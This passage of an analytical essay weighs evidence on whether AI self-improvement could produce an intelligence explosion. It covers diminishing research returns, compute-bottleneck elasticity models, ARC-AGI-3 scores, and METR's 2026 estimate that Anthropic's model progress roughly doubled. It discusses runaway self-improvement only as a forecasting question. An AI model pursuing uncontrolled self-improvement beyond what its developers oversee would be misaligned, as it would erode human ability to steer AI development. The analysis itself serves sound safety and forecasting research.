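So the general claim is false, but GDP is weak evidence for a fast takeoff, because an economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Yudkowsky replied that some feedback loops run much faster than others, such as the neutron chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. That is a good reason to expect fast thinking, but a weaker one to expect fast chip factories.

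Chollet's strongest evidence was the pace of scientific progress. He had argued in a 2012 essay, *The Singularity Is Not Coming*, that this progress had been linear although the resources going into science had grown exponentially. In 2017 he added that physics did not advance more in 1950–2000 than in 1900–1950, and that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. He attributed this partly to researchers needing ever longer training and working in ever narrower fields.

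Yudkowsky wrote, "I broadly agree with respect to recent history," but he blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hamper a single unified agent. He added that every new human has to start learning from nothing, whereas one can copy software. The point about copying is sound, but he offered no evidence that bureaucracies were to blame. Barak, by contrast, thought science had been accelerating, because it produces tools such as computer simulations that speed up further science.

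Mathematics, at least, no longer fits Chollet's description. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists two results from this year: OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude.

For science as a whole, the dispute is hard to settle because nobody has an agreed unit of progress, and the choice of unit changes the conclusion. Suppose Chollet is right that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Each unit of progress then costs some constant multiple of the one before, which is eventually steeper than Naam's square law or any other power. If AI research ability rises in those same units, total effort is $E = e^I$ instead of $I^p$, and the equation for a single AI becomes

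$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I e^{-I},$$

which soon falls almost to zero. But suppose instead that each unit of progress multiplies a researcher's output by a constant factor. The same history then fits an ordinary power law, and the loop could fade or run away depending on the exponent. A straight line on Chollet's graph is compatible with both.

### Thorstad's fishing pond

Thorstad makes the argument from diminishing returns more carefully, with figures. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased agricultural research spending by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

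His most relevant example is computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad argues that AI researchers would not escape this, because new ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking. That is correct, but the eighteenfold figure is less damaging than it sounds. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in that period. An eighteenfold increase over 21 doublings means that each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the one before. The difficulty exponent for chips is therefore about 0.2, and Intel's experience had already placed it below 1.

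An exponent that low would favor an explosion if transistor counts measured the ability to do research, but Thorstad gives good reason to doubt that they do. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. Those gains raise the same problem of units as Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear. Bloom's figure shows how quickly chips got harder to improve, but a forecast also requires an estimate of how much each improvement adds to research ability.

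Thorstad also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue indefinitely. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This supports Chollet's argument that growth follows S-shaped curves. However, such a curve can rise a long way before it flattens, and 11 billion is nearly seven times the population of 1900.

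How far machine intelligence would have to rise depends on what one is worried about. Thorstad argues against the claim that its growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Davidson and his co-author reply that a weaker version of the hypothesis has much better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

### Chollet's later position and ARC-AGI-3

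In 2017 Chollet wrote of superhuman AIs "developed collectively over centuries". He now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2030, but he still rejects the idea that intelligence can rise without limit. He sees intelligence as a conversion ratio, or how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills, and he thinks this ratio has an upper bound.

The bound is plausible, since no learner can get more out of its evidence than the evidence contains, but it limits efficiency, not output. Similarly, a country can generate more electricity by building more power stations, even though none can be more than 100% efficient. An AI that learned as efficiently as possible could still run faster, remember more and work in millions of copies. Yudkowsky had already described this kind of mistake in 2017 as "bounded, therefore harmless". His example was a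 supernova, which is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

Chollet's benchmarks, the ARC-AGI series, test how well a system adapts to tasks it has never seen. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the system sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need on their first attempt. When Chollet (2026) introduced the benchmark in March, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

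Scores then rose very quickly. They also depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes, while a "provider adapter" also keeps its earlier reasoning.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
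| Gemini 4 Argon, by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, by December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, by December | 81.2% | – |

The first score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the second from Zeng and colleagues, and the December scores from Faisal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores and reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. So most people are evidently below the upper bound of efficiency, at least in these games.

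Chollet's 2017 essay argued that much of intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools and surroundings. The difference between the two columns is relevant to this claim because the same model gains 30 points or more from a change in the software around it. Surroundings can limit intelligence, but people can remove some of those limits within a few weeks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its researchers tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in July by letting the model retain its reasoning and compress long histories.

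High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that AI systems can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, but not that they can come up with the new ideas that long-running self-improvement would require. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, plans to test that ability with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

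## Compute limits and measured self-improvement, 2025 and 2026

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much AI research would speed up if only the thinking got faster, but neither measured it. Economists had long asked a similar question about factories, where extra workers only partly make up for a shortage of machines. From 2025, researchers applied the formula economists use for this question to AI developers, with research compute in place of machines.

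### How far thinking can replace compute

Let $K$ be research compute, $L$ the amount of thinking that people and AI systems do, and $Y$ the research output per year. The formula is

$$Y = \left(aK^r + (1-a)L^r\right)^{1/r},$$

where $a$ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-r)$. Above 1, thinking can replace compute fairly easily. Below 1, the scarce input limits output, however much there is of the other. At exactly 1 the formula becomes $K^a L^{1-a}$.

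Suppose that compute stays fixed, the amount of thinking rises 1,000 times, as in Yudkowsky's example, and $a$ is 0.5.

| Elasticity | $r$ | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 0 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 266 times | No limit |

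An elasticity of 0.5 gives Amdahl's law exactly, with half of the work waiting on compute. Higher elasticities account for researchers reorganizing their work around the shortage, for example by running fewer, better experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, lowering the weight $a$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the limit from 2 to 10.

Taken at face value, Yudkowsky's guesses of a 50-fold speed-up from faster thinking and a fivefold speed-up from faster computers fit an elasticity of about 0.88 between thinking and compute, with a weight of about 0.32. Compute is therefore a bottleneck under his own guesses, but it limits the speed-up to around 4,000 times. Knowing that the elasticity is below 1 is of little use without knowing how far below 1 it is.

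### Two estimates from the same four developers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI developers bought. The elasticity is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when researchers' wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. It is high if firms can easily replace researchers with compute, and close to zero if they need the two in fixed proportions.

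Their data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using raw research compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute a weak constraint. When they instead used the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more thinking can't substitute for experiments at all.

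The estimates differ because the price of a computation and the price of a frontier experiment moved in opposite directions. Computation became far cheaper relative to wages, and firms bought much more of it per employee, which makes it look easy to substitute compute for researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that running an experiment at close to their size became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. Firms still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they couldn't do without those experiments.

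Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is a good basis for a forecast. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this means assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, and that the estimate using those experiments could therefore be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of that regression, so only changes in headcount identify the elasticity. The estimate of 2.58 rests on somewhat better data, but it ignores the growth of the models that researchers have to test.

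The paper is more useful for explaining what each elasticity would imply. If the elasticity is above 1, better algorithms can set off an explosion on fixed hardware, as long as the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it is below 1, unlimited growth requires each percentage improvement in algorithms to be easier than the last. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion too. This result concerns only unlimited growth, though, and a loop that stopped accelerating at 30 times today's pace would still change the world very quickly.

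### Davidson's case that compute limits bind late

Skeptics at the research group Epoch AI took their elasticity from American manufacturing, where one estimate is 0.7. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 would limit the speed-up to about six times. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. He thinks $r$ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

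Economists have mostly measured elasticities where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change the corresponding ratio by many orders of magnitude. The factory estimates also cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best.

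His better argument is that compute is only a means of running experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the input that the skeptics hold fixed grows along with the AI workforce. Researchers can also test ideas on small models or stop unpromising runs early, options with no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

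Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He gives it a 10–40% chance. He expects compute limits to matter little until the AI workforce has grown enormously, but the formula implies they matter sooner. With 1,000 times as much thinking, research at $r = -0.2$ runs at a third of its speed at $r = 0$, and with 100,000 times as much, it runs at about a sixteenth.

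The strongest answer to Davidson is that a method may work on a small model but fail on a large one, so researchers may need tests close to full size. Whitfill and Wu tried to count these frontier experiments. Better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them, because developers also use those algorithms in the largest models, which raises the standard for a full-size test.

Davidson replies that, by this argument, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so frontier experiments became scarcer, yet progress did not slow. This is a good reply to the view that the number of such experiments determines the speed of progress. It is less convincing as a prediction about fixed hardware, because hardware grew throughout that decade. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive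 Self-Improvement*, point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. If larger models make new improvements possible, a year without new chips would be unlike any year on record.

### Naam's return to the question

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how to measure the whole loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep it going, with no growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. Let $A$ be the efficiency of algorithms, $\dot A$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of AI systems. Write $\varepsilon_{X,Z}$ for the percentage by which $X$ rises when $Z$ rises 1%. The condition is then

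$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term represents how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. The product represents the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. For the single AI in Naam's 2014 argument, the first term is $1-p$ and the product is 1, which again requires the difficulty exponent $p$ to be below 1.

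To quantify this, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimated an increase of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they think the figure has been rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose". They added that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

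In September, Naam (2026) used the same model in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* to reach a more skeptical conclusion. He estimated that the loop is five to ten times too weak even to sustain itself. He compared measured progress with the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. He also converted Epoch index scores into METR's time horizons, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, and compared them with OpenAI's data on its own research. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested.

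Naam's 2014 argument rested on an analogy with chemistry. He now uses data on AI research, and he asks whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself rather than whether it has a ceiling. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and he expects progress that is "incredibly rapid" by the standards of almost any other technology. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

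His most striking figures come from OpenAI, where the average researcher used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.1, so doubling the tokens would bring only 7% more experiments.

But the fitted curve means little unless its axes measure the right things. Tokens measure how much AI a company uses, not how capable the AI is. The number of experiments is also a doubtful measure of progress, because an AI that chose better experiments could speed up research without running more of them. And if OpenAI's researchers were already using all their compute, extra tokens could hardly have raised the number of experiments much. If so, the figure supports a compute bottleneck, but it is weak evidence on whether AI-generated ideas have diminishing returns.

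The size of the gap is also uncertain. A current return of 9% per index point, against the 15% needed, is a shortfall of 1.7 times, much smaller than Naam's 5 to 10 times. If he measured loop strength in the same way, his range would put the current return at only 1.5–3%. Both calculations are tentative, and their disagreement about the same model is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, Naam (2026) addresses the weakest part of his 2014 argument, its omission of growing numbers of AIs. He now argues that many agents working in parallel mostly finish problems faster, and that their advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. His evidence is better than an assumption that copies' contributions add up. But he extends the experimental curves to a billion agents, and this is open to the same objection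 Davidson makes to using factory data so far outside its range. About 10,000 agents also produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, although nobody has shown how many were needed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes him as saying that AI improves very fast wherever it can check its answers and practice thousands of times. But checking an idea in AI research can take far more compute than checking a proof, so mathematics is weak evidence against a compute bottleneck.

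### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company based the estimate on its own models' ratings, and people still supervised the work. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress. Amdahl's law supports his objection, because even if Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. The gain would be smaller still if Claude led projects that nobody would otherwise have done.

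Counts of code have the same weakness but allow a rough inference. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that this doesn't mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the code is of similar quality and length, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff working four times faster would speed up AI progress by only 1.75 times.

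The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3.

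METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its researchers guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. By Redwood Research's conversion, a multiplier of 1.7 would require staff to work almost four times faster. Redwood had earlier estimated, with low confidence, about 1.55 times for Anthropic, so either AI assistance has improved greatly since then or one of the guesses is wrong.

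The objection about the axes of Naam's figures also applies here. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and "twice as fast" means twice as many index points per year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks, while high scores on Epoch's depend more on mathematics. Coding is probably more relevant to self-improvement, but it is also where one would expect AI to have advanced most.

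Even so, the assessment counts against Naam's claim, made a few weeks earlier, that there was no sign of acceleration, because there now seems to be one at Anthropic. It does not refute his claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period. An acceleration can be real and mostly due to AI but still be unable to continue on fixed resources.

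### What each view predicts

If compute is a tight bottleneck, the speed-up in AI research should level off when AI labor grows faster than research compute. More AI activity should then produce few extra experiments, as it did at OpenAI, and the developers with the most compute should pull ahead. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against a limit as low as a twofold speed-up, but not against a limit of tenfold or thirtyfold.

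If returns diminish, progress can speed up only while spending rises even faster. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith summarizes, reported results that fit this pattern. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had cost more, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also expects AI tools to bring at least a year of rapid progress without a fast takeoff.

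If a runaway occurs, the pace should keep rising even after compute growth slows. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the return per index point would rise from about 9% to more than 15%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling can't show that the acceleration compounds, because coding agents could have raised the pace once, leaving it at about twice the old level until something else changed.

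Another year of METR's measurements would help tell these apart, especially if researchers could separate the effects of AI from those of growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues have asked developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Some of the relevant evidence already exists, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.
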